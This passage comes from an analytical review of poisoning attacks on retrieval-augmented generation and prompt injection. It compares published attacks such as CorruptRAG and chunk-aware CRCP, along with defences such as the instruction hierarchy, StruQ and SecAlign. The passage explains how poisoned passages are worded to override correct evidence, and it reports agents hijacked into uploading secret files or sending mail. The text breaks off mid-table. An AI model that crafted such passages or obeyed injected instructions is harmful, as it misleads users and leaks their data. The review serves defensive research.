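An attacker usually writes a passage for a particular question, but an agent may search with different words, as the e-mail agents did. Studies disagree about how much this matters. Zou and colleagues had a language model paraphrase each question before the search and found that their attack still worked well. Hu and colleagues found that paraphrasing reduced the success of earlier attacks, including that one, by a further 40–50%. The set-ups may explain the difference. Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question, so the search was less likely to miss them all. Hu and colleagues planted one, inside a longer document that the system then cut into chunks.

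Success falls much less for attacks designed to handle varied wording. It fell by only 7% for Hu and colleagues' own attack, and rewriting the questions made almost no difference to the 40-document attack.

Asking a different question on the same topic is a harder test of a poisoning attack than paraphrasing the original question. Chen, Wang and Zhang adapted Zou and colleagues' method to promote one claim across a topic. The search step found the planted texts for every question they were written for. For other questions on the topic, it found them 91% of the time in a collection of 10,000 documents, but only 10% of the time in one of 100,000.

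### Measuring what chunking removes

Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, argue that earlier attacks fail in fuller systems because attackers optimise whole documents while the systems score chunks. To measure the mismatch, they define a signal retention rate:

signal retention rate = highest similarity between the question and any one chunk ÷ similarity between the question and the whole document

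Suppose a document has a similarity of 0.80 to the question, and its three chunks score 0.56, 0.40 and 0.24. The retention rate is 0.56 / 0.80 = 0.70. Nie and colleagues treat 0.70 as a survival threshold, the level at which rerankers reliably keep a chunk.

Nie and colleagues measured retention on 100 documents for Natural Questions. With chunks of 128 characters, the median for three earlier attacks was 0.32 (Zou and colleagues), 0.30 (Joint-GCG, which optimises a text for the search and the language model together) and 0.34 (The RAG Paradox). Every document from these attacks fell below the threshold of 0.70. Nie and colleagues' own attack, CRCP, is designed to make each piece of a document work by itself wherever the cuts fall. Its median was 0.81, and only 7% of its documents fell below the threshold. For the document in the example, the best chunk would score 0.26 at a retention rate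 of 0.32 and 0.65 at a rate of 0.81.

These 128-character chunks hold about 20 words each, around a sixteenth of the length Microsoft recommends. With 512-character chunks, the medians for the three earlier attacks were already around 0.7.

Nie and colleagues call the threshold "empirical" but show no test from which they derived it. The retention rate also compares a chunk only with its own document, while selection depends on the other chunks in the collection. The chunk that scores 0.56 would make the top five if the fifth-best clean chunk scored 0.50 and miss it if the clean chunk scored 0.60, but its retention rate would be the same in both cases. The similarities also come from the search model, while the threshold is supposed to predict what a different model, the reranker, will keep.

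The low figure for Zou and colleagues' attack is also puzzling. Nie and colleagues tested the version that puts the user's question, word for word, at the start of the planted text. Most such questions fit within 128 characters, so the first chunk should match the question about as well as the whole document does, or better. A document that fits in a single chunk has a retention rate of exactly 1. Hu and colleagues print a 29-word example of a text made with this method, which would fit within 512 characters even with the question added. A median of about 0.7 at that chunk size suggests that Nie and colleagues planted much longer documents. They do not describe these documents, and the way they lengthened the texts could account for much of the result.

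### What the results tables support

Nie and colleagues tested each attack in a system with only a search step and a language model, and again with chunking and reranking added. The table shows the range of success rates across three sets of questions and six language models, including Llama-2-7B, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

| Attack | Search only | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 84–93% | 12–17% |
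| The RAG Paradox | 85–94% | 14–24% |
| Joint-GCG | 88–96% | 27–37% |
| CRCP (chunk-aware) | 90–96% | 89–96% |

Nie and colleagues appear to have rerun all three earlier attacks, since they report results for each on all six models in both systems, and some of those models are newer than the oldest attack. But they don't report some settings needed to judge whether the comparison is fair, such as how many documents they planted per question.

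The results suggest that the added steps stopped the earlier attacks, but they are weaker evidence that chunking did, because these tables add chunking and reranking together and can't separate their effects. Nie and colleagues do not give the chunk size for the second column, but CRCP's figures there match its results at 512 characters and are higher than those at 128. If the chunks were 512 characters long, roughly half of the earlier attacks' documents would have been near or above the survival threshold, yet the attacks succeeded on at most 37% of questions. Reranking, or something else in the set-up, would then have to explain much of the fall in the attacks' success rate.

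Tests of CRCP with parts removed also suggest that reranking can remove poisoned passages, but the results are inconsistent, so the exact figures deserve caution. With GPT-4o on Natural Questions, attack success fell from 92% to 56% without the part aimed at the reranker, and to 43% without the part that keeps each passage coherent. Yet the paper's text describes the reranker part as the most important and gives the loss from removing coherence as only 19 points. In a separate test, cutting the weight of the reranker part to a quarter reduced success to 45%, lower than when that part was removed entirely.

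The scoring also favours the attacker. In the search-only system, Zou and colleagues' attack got the false answer from GPT-4o on 88% of Natural Questions, but the correct answer also appeared in 33% of responses, so at least a fifth must have contained both.

Even so, the models' own resistance is unlikely to explain most of the drop. The same six models gave the attacker's answer on at least 84% of questions without chunking or reranking, and on at least 89% in the fuller system when the false claim came from CRCP. Nie and colleagues do not report exposure, but the identity from the first section gives a rough estimate. With GPT-4o on Natural Questions, the success rate of Zou and colleagues' attack fell from 88.2% to 13.3%. If the injection rate stayed the same, the false claim reached the prompt intact for at most about 15% of questions (13.3 / 88.2).

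Resistance could explain a larger share of the fall. The second system may have put more accurate text beside the false claim, which would lower the injection rate, and CRCP's passages may be more persuasive than the older ones. But for resistance to explain most of a fall of 52 to 80 points, the models would have had to become sceptical of the earlier attacks while still accepting CRCP's claims almost every time. Loss of exposure is the simpler explanation, provided that a model counts as exposed only when the false claim itself reaches the prompt.

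### Protection by accident

Developers choose the chunk size, number of results and reranker by testing which settings give the best answers. Hu and colleagues did this with a set of validation questions and settled on three chunks of 128 tokens each. Earlier attacks did far worse at these settings than their original papers had reported. The smaller chunks, chosen because they suited the questions, also broke up the planted texts.

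An attacker can prepare for documents being split into chunks without knowing where the splits will fall. Hu and colleagues assumed no access to the target system, and their attack succeeded on 88% of questions. Nie and colleagues' attack, CRCP, also doesn't require knowing the chunk size, although they mainly assume access to open models of the same type as the target's. With 128-character chunks, CRCP succeeded on about 80–86% of questions. That fell to 70–77% with late chunking, in which the system processes the whole document before dividing it, so that the numbers representing each chunk also reflect the surrounding text.

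Developers can also remove the protection themselves by using larger chunks. Hu and colleagues found that some of the older attacks worked better as chunks grew. A team that switches from 128-token chunks to the 512-token chunks Microsoft recommends, hoping for better answers, could make its system easier to poison without changing the model or any security setting.

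## Why do models sometimes reject a false passage they have read?

Even if the whole Tim Cook paragraph reaches the prompt after chunking, reranking and filtering, the model may reject it because it conflicts with what the model learned in training or with any accurate passages in the prompt. The paragraph may also be too implausible or too badly written to change the answer. An attacker controls the wording and the number of copies, but not the model's training or the rest of the collection.

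### What the model already knows

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested whether models keep their own answer when a single document contradicts it. The researchers asked six models, all now old, 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places. Each model answered once without help and again with a document in which the researchers had changed the answer. When GPT-4o's first answer was right and the document was wrong, it gave the document's answer 61% of the time and kept its own 33% of the time. In the same situation, the 2024 version of Claude Opus gave the document's answer 31% of the time and kept its own 59% of the time.

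Models were also less likely to accept a false passage when the error was larger. Wu and colleagues multiplied numbers by anything from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and changed names slightly, heavily or absurdly. Because they set the size of each error themselves, this is causal evidence. In one example, the correct maximum daily dose of a drug was 30 mg, and GPT-4o had answered 20 mg without a document. It accepted a document that gave 45 mg but stayed at 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. An attacker would therefore choose a smaller error, which can still do harm in a drug dose.

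Wu and colleagues found that models switched to the document's answer less often when they assigned a higher probability to their own. The slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45, so even going from no confidence to full confidence corresponds to a drop of only 10 to 45 percentage points. The relationship is a correlation, because the study did not manipulate confidence, and questions that a model answers confidently may also differ from the rest in other ways.

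### Correct passages in the same prompt

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested how much accurate text protects a system. They ran 13 attacks on five standard question sets and on two expanded versions of each. For each target question, the medium version adds five passages that support the correct answer, and the large version adds 30. GPT-4o mini wrote these passages, and each begins with the target question so that the search will find it. GPT-4o mini also answered the questions, using the top five search results.

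The retrieval score in this benchmark reaches 1.00 on some question sets, so the researchers must have planted five texts per question, as many as the search returns. The score is then the share of the five places in the prompt that planted texts occupy. The table gives the results for Natural Questions. CorruptRAG is an attack with two versions, AS and AK.

| Attack | Success, original | Success, 5 added | Success, 30 added | Places poisoned, original | Places poisoned, 5 added | Places poisoned, 30 added |
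|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 62% | 11% | 3% | 96% | 48% | 19% |
| The same, tuned to the search model | 64% | 15% | 5% | 96% | 53% | 24% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 89% | 14% | 0% | 86% | 7% | 0% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% | 50% | 20% | 95% | 40% | 17% |

Success fell partly because the added passages pushed planted texts out of the top five, so the model read fewer of them. But the model also rejected more of the false passages it did read. With five passages added, the texts planted by Zou and colleagues still held 48% of the top-five places, so at least 48% of prompts contained one. The attack succeeded on 11% of questions, so the injection rate was at most 23% (11/48). In the original collection, the same reasoning puts the rate between 62% and 65%. Since the researchers changed only the collection, the added passages caused this drop. It is less clear how, because every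 correct passage that entered the prompt also displaced another text, often a planted one.

When more results are retrieved, the correct answers in the extra text seem to matter more than its length. On the expanded sets, a longer list brought in more planted texts, but most attacks did not succeed more often, because correct passages came in too. On the original Natural Questions, a longer list added mostly irrelevant text, and most attacks stayed effective.

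CorruptRAG-AK remained the most successful attack. Its success rate across the five question sets was 47–66% after the medium expansion and 12–44% after the large one, compared with 11–35% and 3–11% for the attack by Zou and colleagues. CorruptRAG-AS collapsed, although the benchmark's introduction names it as the attack that holds up. It failed mainly at retrieval. With 7% of places poisoned, at most 35% of prompts can have contained one of its texts, so its injection rate was still at least 40% (14/35).

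These expansions show the effect of competition, but an ordinary collection rarely contains so much of it. Few real articles begin with the user's exact question, and in the original collection the search usually found only one passage with the correct answer.

Wu and colleagues added four documents that were similar to the question alongside a single false one. GPT-4o then adopted the false value 38% of the time, down from 58%. In the tests where the original document was right, it adopted the correct value almost as often as before (87% instead of 90%). Claude Opus adopted false values slightly less often (24% instead of 29%) but correct ones much less often (78% instead of 90%), so the extra text seems to have weakened the influence of any single document on that model, true or false. The researchers chose the extra documents for their similarity to the question, not for their answers,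 so the test doesn't isolate the effect of correct evidence.

### The wording of the false passage

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* introduced CorruptRAG, which plants a single text per question. The text presents the correct answer as outdated, then states the false one. This gives the model a reason to discount the accurate passages beside it, which probably explains why the attack is more robust to them. When the researchers added correct passages to the system, the success rate of the attack by Zou and colleagues fell from 69% to 14%, while the rates for the two versions of CorruptRAG fell only from 97% to 80% and from 95% to 81%. This result and the benchmark's come from overlapping teams with the same first author, so they do not independently confirm each other.

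The table below shows results for Natural Questions with GPT-4o mini. Each question has one planted text, so the paper's reported recall is the rate at which that text is retrieved. The last column divides the success rate by this recall.

| Attack | Retrieved | Success | Success when retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues (near-gibberish) | 100% | 2% | 2% |
| Zou and colleagues | 99% | 69% | 70% |
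| The same, tuned to the search model | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 98% | 97% | 99% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 98% | 95% | 97% |

CorruptRAG's passages were retrieved slightly less often than those of the three rival attacks in the table, but the attack succeeded much more often. Nearly all of its advantage must therefore come from how the text affected the model's answer once it was retrieved.

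In practice, CorruptRAG texts behave like false claims about the world, although their wording comes close to telling the model which answer to prefer. Defences against injected instructions mostly miss them. A language model that screened for such instructions caught 95% of ordinary instruction payloads but only 10% of CorruptRAG texts, and a warning in the prompt against injected instructions hardly affected CorruptRAG.

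The order of a poisoned text can affect whether the attack succeeds, even when the content stays the same. A CorruptRAG-AS text consists of a copy of the user's question, a dismissal of the correct answer and the false claim, in that order. Putting the false claim before the dismissal lowered retrieval from 98% to 95% and attack success from 97% to 88%. Lost retrieval can account for only about three of those nine points. Moving the copied question from the start of the text to the end left retrieval at 98% but lowered success to 78%. Both changes are controlled, but the second is easier to interpret because retrieval stayed the same.

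The position of the question may matter because models give weight to signs that a passage is relevant. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected real web paragraphs that gave opposite answers to contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave models from 2023 one paragraph from each side and counted how often the model's answer agreed with each paragraph. Adding one opening line that said the text was about the question made models agree with a paragraph substantially more often. Adding scientific references or extra information, or making the tone more objective, had no effect or made models agree with the paragraph less often, compared with a control edit that only thanked the reader.

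These edits are causal evidence about wording, with two limits. The researchers told the models to use only the supplied text, to keep trained knowledge from influencing the answers. Many of the questions also have no settled answer, so a model that favoured a text didn't necessarily accept something false. The finding still matters for poisoned passages because, as Chang and colleagues suspected, the line that makes a text look relevant to a search engine can also make the model favour it.

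Whether a model accepts a false passage also depends on how well the passage is written. Zhang and colleagues reran the attack of Zou and colleagues on Natural Questions, varying the models that wrote the false passages and answered the questions. When GPT-4o mini did both, the attack succeeded on 62% of questions. When GPT-4.1 wrote the passages and GPT-4o mini still answered, it succeeded on 84%, even though the retrieval score was slightly lower (0.93 instead of 0.96). GPT-4o mini had often failed to produce a passage that supported the false answer within the permitted number of attempts. A low success rate in a published test may therefore be due more to poorly written passages than to the answering model's ability to reject false ones.

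### Position and number of copies

The evidence on how a passage's position in the prompt affects the answer is weaker. Earlier work had shown that the order of evidence can bias a model's answer, so Wan and colleagues ran each pair of paragraphs in both orders and averaged the results, which removes the effect without measuring it. The order tests on CorruptRAG varied the order within a passage, not the passage's place among the five results. The public e-mail contest compared different positions but changed the number of e-mails at the same time.

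The number of copies is also hard to judge. *Practical Poisoning Attacks* and the benchmark both tested the method of Zou and colleagues with GPT-4o mini and the same search model, one with a single planted text per question and the other with five:

| Question set | One planted text | Five planted texts |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 69% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | 83% | 81% |
| MS MARCO | 69% | 81% |

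Five copies did clearly better on only one of the three sets. The comparison is uncontrolled because the studies used different questions and similarity formulas. In a small test, De Stefano and colleagues found that a second malicious article appeared to help the attack. Extra copies should matter most where there are accurate passages to displace, and these collections had few.

On the HotpotQA benchmark, GPT-4o mini still answered 13% of the questions correctly even though planted texts filled essentially all five places in the prompt. With almost no genuine passages to read, it probably relied on what it had learned in training, although some of the badly written planted texts may have contained the right answer.

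### Newer models and reasoning

Reasoning models might notice a passage that contradicts everything else, because they work through a problem in writing before they answer. *AdversarialCoT* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with one planted document per question. It reported the retrieval rate and the success rate among retrieved cases separately, which few studies do.

One experiment compared two models with seven billion parameters, one ordinary and one trained on the output of a reasoning model. The search step returned a plain false sentence for 99% of questions. Once retrieved, the sentence changed the ordinary model's answer in 32% of cases and the reasoning model's in 24%. The longer passages from Zou and colleagues changed the answer in 59% and 52% of cases, respectively. With about 100 questions per test, chance could explain gaps of this size, so reasoning seems to offer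 modest protection at best.

Song and colleagues then wrote documents that imitate how a reasoning model weighs evidence and reaches a conclusion. The search found the first drafts less often (for 74% of questions), but when it did, they succeeded in 72% of cases with the ordinary model and 76% with the reasoning model. The questions for which it found them may have been easier to attack. Over all questions, the drafts did slightly worse than the passages of Zou and colleagues on the ordinary model (53% against 58%) and slightly better on the reasoning model (56% against 51%).

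First drafts of the poisoned documents, when retrieved, changed between 23% and 55% of answers on three large reasoning models from 2025 (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and GLM-4.5). After up to three rounds of revision against the same model, the range was 54–83%, and retrieval also improved. Song and colleagues revised only their own attack, which imitates a model's reasoning, so the revised figures can't show that this approach is better than others. The revised documents usually worked less well on other models. Success fell by as much as 65%, though it rose in a few cases.

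Models of the same generation can differ greatly in their resistance to false passages. Of the ten that Zhang and colleagues compared in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was much more resistant than the others, especially to attacks meant to produce a particular answer. None of these tests of false evidence included a model released in 2026, so the rates may not hold for current systems.

### The cost of distrust

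Making the model rely less on retrieved text might lower the injection rate, but it would work against the purpose of the system, which is to have the model defer to that text. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 9% of the news questions correctly from its training alone and 97% with an accurate document. A model that relied only on its training would reject both the Tim Cook paragraph and an accurate report that OpenAI had a new CEO.

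Wu and colleagues tried a selective kind of distrust. Their rule compared how confident the model was with and without the document, relative to its usual confidence in each situation, and used the answer that scored higher. GPT-4o then followed wrong documents in 21% of conflicts where it had known the right answer, instead of 61%. But it also kept a wrong answer despite a correct document in 17% of cases, instead of 4%. (The paper prints half these values, because it divides by both kinds of conflict together.)

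The rule therefore prevented about 39 errors in every 100 conflicts where the document was wrong, and caused about 13 in every 100 where it was right. It reduces errors overall only if the document is wrong in more than about a quarter of all conflicts (13/52). This threshold is 37% for GPT-3.5 and 52% for Llama 3. Accuracy rose because the benchmark contained equal numbers of both kinds of conflict. In a well-kept collection, most conflicts probably arise because the model's knowledge is missing or out of date, and there the rule would do more harm than good unless a poisoned answer is much worse than an outdated one.

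Another option is to search only when the model's confidence is low. FLARE, a system that works this way, was robust in the benchmark because it often skipped retrieval, which kept the poisoned text out of its input. This can protect only facts that the model learned in training, and a model may have high confidence in a fact that has since changed.

Asking the model to check passages against its own knowledge helped little against false evidence. On Natural Questions, InstructRAG, which does this in the prompt, lowered the success rate of Zou and colleagues' attack only from 62% to 57%.

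### Agreement and source as grounds for trust

The usual reply is that trust can be a matter of degree. People believe a surprising report more readily when several sources confirm it or when its source has a good record, and a RAG system could weigh retrieved passages in the same way.

An attacker can easily produce several passages that agree. On the original Natural Questions, the search usually returned only one passage that supported the correct answer. If a system chose the answer with the most supporting passages, two false passages that agreed would be enough to make it give the attacker's answer on those questions. Such a system would also be slow to accept true news, since the first accurate report of a new CEO has no other report to confirm it.

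RobustRAG, a defence in the benchmark, gets an answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers using their most common keywords. On HotpotQA, it cut the success rate of the attack by Zou and colleagues from 81% to 36% and raised correct answers from 13% to 40%. Planted texts filled essentially every place in those prompts, so combining the answers should have favoured the attacker. The improvement must therefore have come from something other than agreement between passages. Perhaps the model relied more on its own knowledge when it read the passages one at a time.

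TrustRAG instead groups the retrieved passages by similarity, removes those that look planted, and has the model answer from the remaining passages and its own knowledge. Against the same attack, the attack's success rate fell to 5% on Natural Questions and 6% on HotpotQA. But the system answered only 68% and 60% of the questions correctly, compared with 82% and 92% for an ordinary system that was not under attack. Zhang and colleagues found in the logs that TrustRAG often discarded all five passages even when all were genuine. The loss was especially clear in the expanded collections, where many genuine passages make the same point and, from the text alone, can look much like a coordinated attack.

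These results also provide little evidence about attacks that plant only one passage. The benchmark used five planted texts per question even for CorruptRAG, which was designed to work with one, and a single planted text has no near-copies that could reveal it as an attack.

Agreement between passages counts as evidence only if they come from independent sources and the system has information about their origin that the attacker did not write. Wan and colleagues gave their models only text, without web addresses or publication dates. The models gave no extra weight to scientific references, which was in one respect fortunate because an attacker can add references to any passage. Wan and colleagues suggest telling models how trustworthy each source is, or limiting the search to trusted sources.

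With this information, a system could treat five passages from one account as a single source. This is easier in a company wiki, where authors log in under their own names, than on the open web, where one person can run several sites. The approach fails when the attacker can edit a page the system trusts. A strict list of trusted sources would also exclude accurate information that appears only elsewhere.

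## When does a model obey an instruction in a retrieved page?

To judge whether a retrieved claim is true, a system needs evidence about the world or about the claim's author. Developers can apply a simpler rule to instructions, which is that the model should not obey any in a retrieved page, whoever wrote it. Getting a model to follow this rule is hard because an instruction in the marmalade recipe to write a line of verse reaches the model in the same stream of text as the user's question.

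### Ranks of authority

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that injections succeed because models often give a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's. They compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full administrator rights. Their remedy, developed at OpenAI, was to train the model to give the developer's system message the highest priority, followed by the user's messages, the model's own earlier output, and finally the output of tools, which includes search results and retrieved documents.

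A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is "aligned", meaning that it fits the goals and rules of the higher-ranked instructions. For example, an assistant that a developer has set up to sell cars should speak Spanish if the user asks. An instruction is "misaligned" if it opposes the higher-ranked ones, such as a demand to sell a car for $1, or is unrelated to them. The model should ignore a misaligned instruction where it can, and refuse if it cannot otherwise proceed.

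A web page can contain an aligned instruction. Wallace and colleagues give the example of a link labelled "Click here" for a basketball score the user wants. For training, however, they assumed that every instruction found while browsing or using a tool was misaligned, and they named this assumption as something to refine later.

The assumption matters because a ranking doesn't stop a harmless-looking injection by itself. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a later OpenAI paper, express the ranking as a formula. B₀ is the set of all possible responses, and Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of source i, counting down from system to developer, user and tool:

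Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Each source narrows the choice of responses unless its instructions conflict with those of a higher-priority source. Suppose a user asks how much sugar the marmalade needs, and the retrieved recipe contains an instruction to end the response in verse. A response can give the amount and end in verse, so the formula, applied literally, keeps the verse. The injection fails only if a further rule prevents retrieved text from narrowing the choice at all.

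### The rule in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI (2025) has such a rule in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. The October 2025 version has five levels of authority (root, system, developer, user and guideline) and a final category, "No Authority", which covers tool messages, the model's own messages, and quoted or untrusted text inside other messages. The model should look for instructions only in the Model Spec and in the unquoted text of system, developer and user messages, and should ignore instructions anywhere else unless a higher-ranked instruction delegates authority to them.

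The 2024 Model Spec, which thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, ranked tools last but already required models to treat instructions in tool outputs and quoted text as information. The document has changed since October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no change to this rule in the 18 August 2026 update, but they mention a few unspecified small changes.

A user can delegate authority to a retrieved page, for example by telling an assistant to follow the steps on a company wiki page. In one of the Model Spec's worked examples, an attacker has added steps to such a page that switch off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator rights. The rule about authority can't settle this case, because the user did tell the assistant to follow the page. The assistant has to notice that the steps are unlike anything an IT department would normally ask for, and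 it should then stop and ask the user to confirm.

The rule also depends on the developer labelling the text correctly. If a template combines the retrieved chunks with the user's question in one ordinary user message, without marking the chunks as quoted or untrusted, the poisoned passage formally has the same rank as the question. Wallace and colleagues warned about this design in 2024 and advised developers to put the task and the third-party text in separate messages. The Model Spec offers a partial fallback in another example, where a user pastes in an article with a postscript containing an instruction to search the user's e-mail. The assistant drafts the requested summary and asks whether the user intended the instruction.

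All of this describes intended behaviour. OpenAI states in the same document that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### How the training examples are built

Wallace and colleagues used a different method for each kind of instruction. To teach a model to follow aligned instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts and put the parts at different levels of the hierarchy. They then trained the model to give the response it would have given if the whole request had come from the top level.

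For misaligned instructions, the target was the response the model would have given without them. To build examples with retrieved pages, the researchers started from existing records of a model browsing the web. They trained a second model to insert instructions into the search results and rewarded it whenever it confused the first. They then trained the first model to produce its original answer despite the inserted text. In the marmalade case, the target would give the amount of sugar, with no verse and no comment on the request for verse.

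In tasks such as translating or summarising a text, the researchers treated every instruction inside the text as data. One of their training examples asks for the main verbs in a passage that tells the reader to become a greeting bot and output a greeting. The correct response is "are, output", two verbs from the injection. To produce such responses, they gave a model a written warning not to follow instructions in the text and discarded the cases where the injection worked anyway. They then trained on the remaining responses with the warning removed, so that the model would behave as if the warning were always there.

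They applied this training to GPT-3.5 Turbo and compared it with a copy given the same additional training without the hierarchy examples. Resistance improved on all the main tests, by up to 63%, with the largest gain on attempts to extract the system message. It also improved by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of training, including instructions returned by tools other than the browser. The model followed harmless lower-ranked instructions nearly as often as before on most tests, but did worse on two sets of harmless requests designed to resemble attacks or to probe the system message.

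OpenAI ran all these tests on its own model, which is now long out of date, using attacks prepared in advance. Wallace and colleagues expected the model to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks. The lasting result is that the trained model resisted attacks much better than the untrained model did with a written warning, a system message that set out the whole hierarchy and put text from tools at the bottom. Adding this message to the trained model sometimes helped a little more.

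### Marking data apart from instructions

A written warning only adds text to the prompt. The model may never have been trained to follow the rule it describes, and an attacker can write text that argues against it. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) says that providers train the ranking into their models because constraints written in the prompt are neither stable nor guaranteed to hold against hostile text in a tool's output.

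StruQ, published by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2024, is one of three related methods that train a model to separate instructions from data. It puts the developer's instruction and the outside text into separate slots, divided by reserved markers, and deletes any copies of those markers from the outside text so that an attacker can't forge a boundary. The model is then trained on examples in which the outside text contains a planted instruction and the target response follows only the developer's instruction.

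SecAlign, from Berkeley and Meta, keeps the separate slots but trains the model on two responses to each example. The preferred response follows the real instruction, and the rejected one follows the planted instruction. Training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, whereas StruQ trains only on responses that follow the real instruction. For a request to summarise an e-mail, the preferred response might report that Bob wants to meet at ten, and the rejected one might announce that the assistant has forwarded the whole inbox to Bob.

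Meta SecAlign applies a version of this training to Meta's Llama models, which are already trained to chat and follow instructions. It adds a message type for untrusted data alongside the usual system and user messages. This gives developers a dedicated place for retrieved chunks, which the single-template design lacks.

| Method | How the model can tell what is data | What training adds |
|---|---|---|
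| Written warning | A description in ordinary words | Nothing |
| Instruction hierarchy | The type of message | Responses that follow aligned instructions and disregard misaligned ones |
| StruQ | Reserved markers, which the system strips from outside text | Responses that answer only the real instruction |
| SecAlign | Reserved markers, as in StruQ | Pairs of preferred and rejected responses |
| Meta SecAlign | A separate message type for untrusted data | Pairs of preferred and rejected responses |

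Wallace and colleagues named two differences between their approach and StruQ. Theirs has several levels instead of two, and it teaches the model to follow compatible instructions in the data slot, whereas StruQ teaches it to ignore all of them. The second difference mostly disappears for retrieved pages, because Wallace and colleagues also trained their model to ignore every instruction in a retrieved page.

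More recent work extends training on preferred and rejected responses. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adapts SecAlign's method to five levels, which can conflict in ten pairings. For seven of these, the researchers could assemble the rejected response from existing data, but the other three called for more nuanced refusals. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) pairs conflicting text-processing instructions and runs a small program for each to produce the right and wrong responses, so no language model has to judge them. Its training examples cover only conflicts between system and user messages in English. The researchers use parts of IHEval, a benchmark for instruction hierarchies, to test how far the training carries over to other conflicts.

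If the real instruction in the training examples always comes in the same position or always concerns the same kind of task, a model can learn to recognise it by position or task instead of by source. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning produced shortcuts of this kind.

### One e-mail with a request in it

Suppose an assistant has access to a user's mailbox, and the user is organising an office move. One of the retrieved e-mails appears to come from the removal company. It confirms the date and ends with a request to send the floor plan to an address given below. What the assistant should do with that sentence depends on what the user asked for and on who really wrote the e-mail:

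| Situation | What the sentence is | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a summary of the e-mails about the move | Data | Mention that the company wants the floor plan, and send nothing |
| The user asks what the move will cost | Data with no bearing on the question | Give the cost |
| The user asks the assistant to deal with whatever the company needs | Part of the task | Send the plan, if the sender and the address are genuine |
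| An attacker wrote the e-mail | An intrusion | Send nothing, and perhaps alert the user |

The sentence is the same in every row, so the model can't classify it from the wording alone. The prompt contains the user's request, but usually little reliable evidence about who wrote the e-mail.

When the user only wants a summary, a strict rule against obeying retrieved text gives the right result whether the company or an attacker wrote the sentence. The same rule would make the assistant useless to a user who wants it to deal with the company's requests. For that user, the model must judge each request by how well it fits the job it was given. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI advises users to give agents specific instructions instead of broad access and vague directions. A narrow task helps because fewer of the requests in a mailbox could plausibly belong to it.

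Even when the user's task is narrow, an injected instruction can resemble it. For example, an e-mail might ask that any summary of the thread include a link to the "updated schedule". This doesn't oppose the user's request or change the subject, so it fits neither of Wallace and colleagues' descriptions of a misaligned instruction. A human assistant who trusted the sender would probably include the link. By contrast, a request to send out the user's passwords has nothing to do with a summary and looks dangerous in any setting.

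In an example from the Model Spec, a user gives her income and social security number and asks whether she qualifies for a tax credit. The assistant finds a page that recommends an instant check, which involves visiting a web address containing both numbers. Visiting it could give her private details to whoever runs the site, even though it would look like an ordinary step towards answering her question. Under the Model Spec, the assistant should keep looking for a more legitimate source.

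Test results are consistent with the view that task-like requests are the hardest to resist. In the mailbox tests by Chang and colleagues, a single GPT-4o agent almost always sent the mass mailing and almost never ran the script, though the two payloads differed in wording as well as in how routine they looked. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which means manipulating people with plausible requests, more than crude commands to override earlier instructions. This is the company's account of its own experience, and it includes little information on how often such attacks succeed.

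### How well the hierarchy holds now

Guo and colleagues measured how much a model that already followed a hierarchy could improve with further training. They gave GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, simple tasks with a top-ranked rule, such as keeping a PIN secret or replying only in a set format. Before each training step, an attacking model tried lower-ranked messages against it and used feedback to revise them. A short program, rather than a second language model, checked whether the response had kept the rule.

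Two of the tests measured resistance to prompt injection without changing the system message. In OpenAI's internal test, attacks tried to make an agent do harm, such as sending malicious e-mails. The original model resisted 44% of these attacks and the trained model resisted 100% (rounded). On CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark that also includes other conflicts between instructions, the score rose only from 88% to 91%.

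The large gain on the internal set shows that training on simple rule-keeping tasks can carry over to agents. But the attacks in that set were fixed in advance and not revised against the trained model, so the result doesn't show that the model can no longer be hijacked. The change on the public benchmark was much smaller, which is another reason not to treat 100% as a general rate.

Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models on the training tasks, usually with a $510 bounty for success. These people could revise their attempts, but they were attacking general rules, such as the secret PIN, with no retrieved pages involved. They broke 36% of tasks on the original model, with an average of 33 attempts per task. On the trained model they broke 12% with an average of 52 attempts, and 7% with an average of 43 when a second copy of the model checked each response. The success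 rates per attempt were 1.5%, 0.4% and 0.2%, respectively.

Ye and colleagues ran a test closer to the office-move example. They asked an agent to summarise a web page containing a hidden request to upload a file of secrets. The agent could run commands on the computer and access the file. An attack counted as successful only if the agent uploaded the file, and the researchers did not revise their attacks after failures. When the request was written as a plain command from the user, it succeeded in 0–2% of attempts on most of the OpenAI models tested and in 26% on the small open model gpt-oss-20b. When they added text imitating a source the model is more likely to obey, success rose to 56–70% on every model.

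| Test | Who ran it | Attempts and safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
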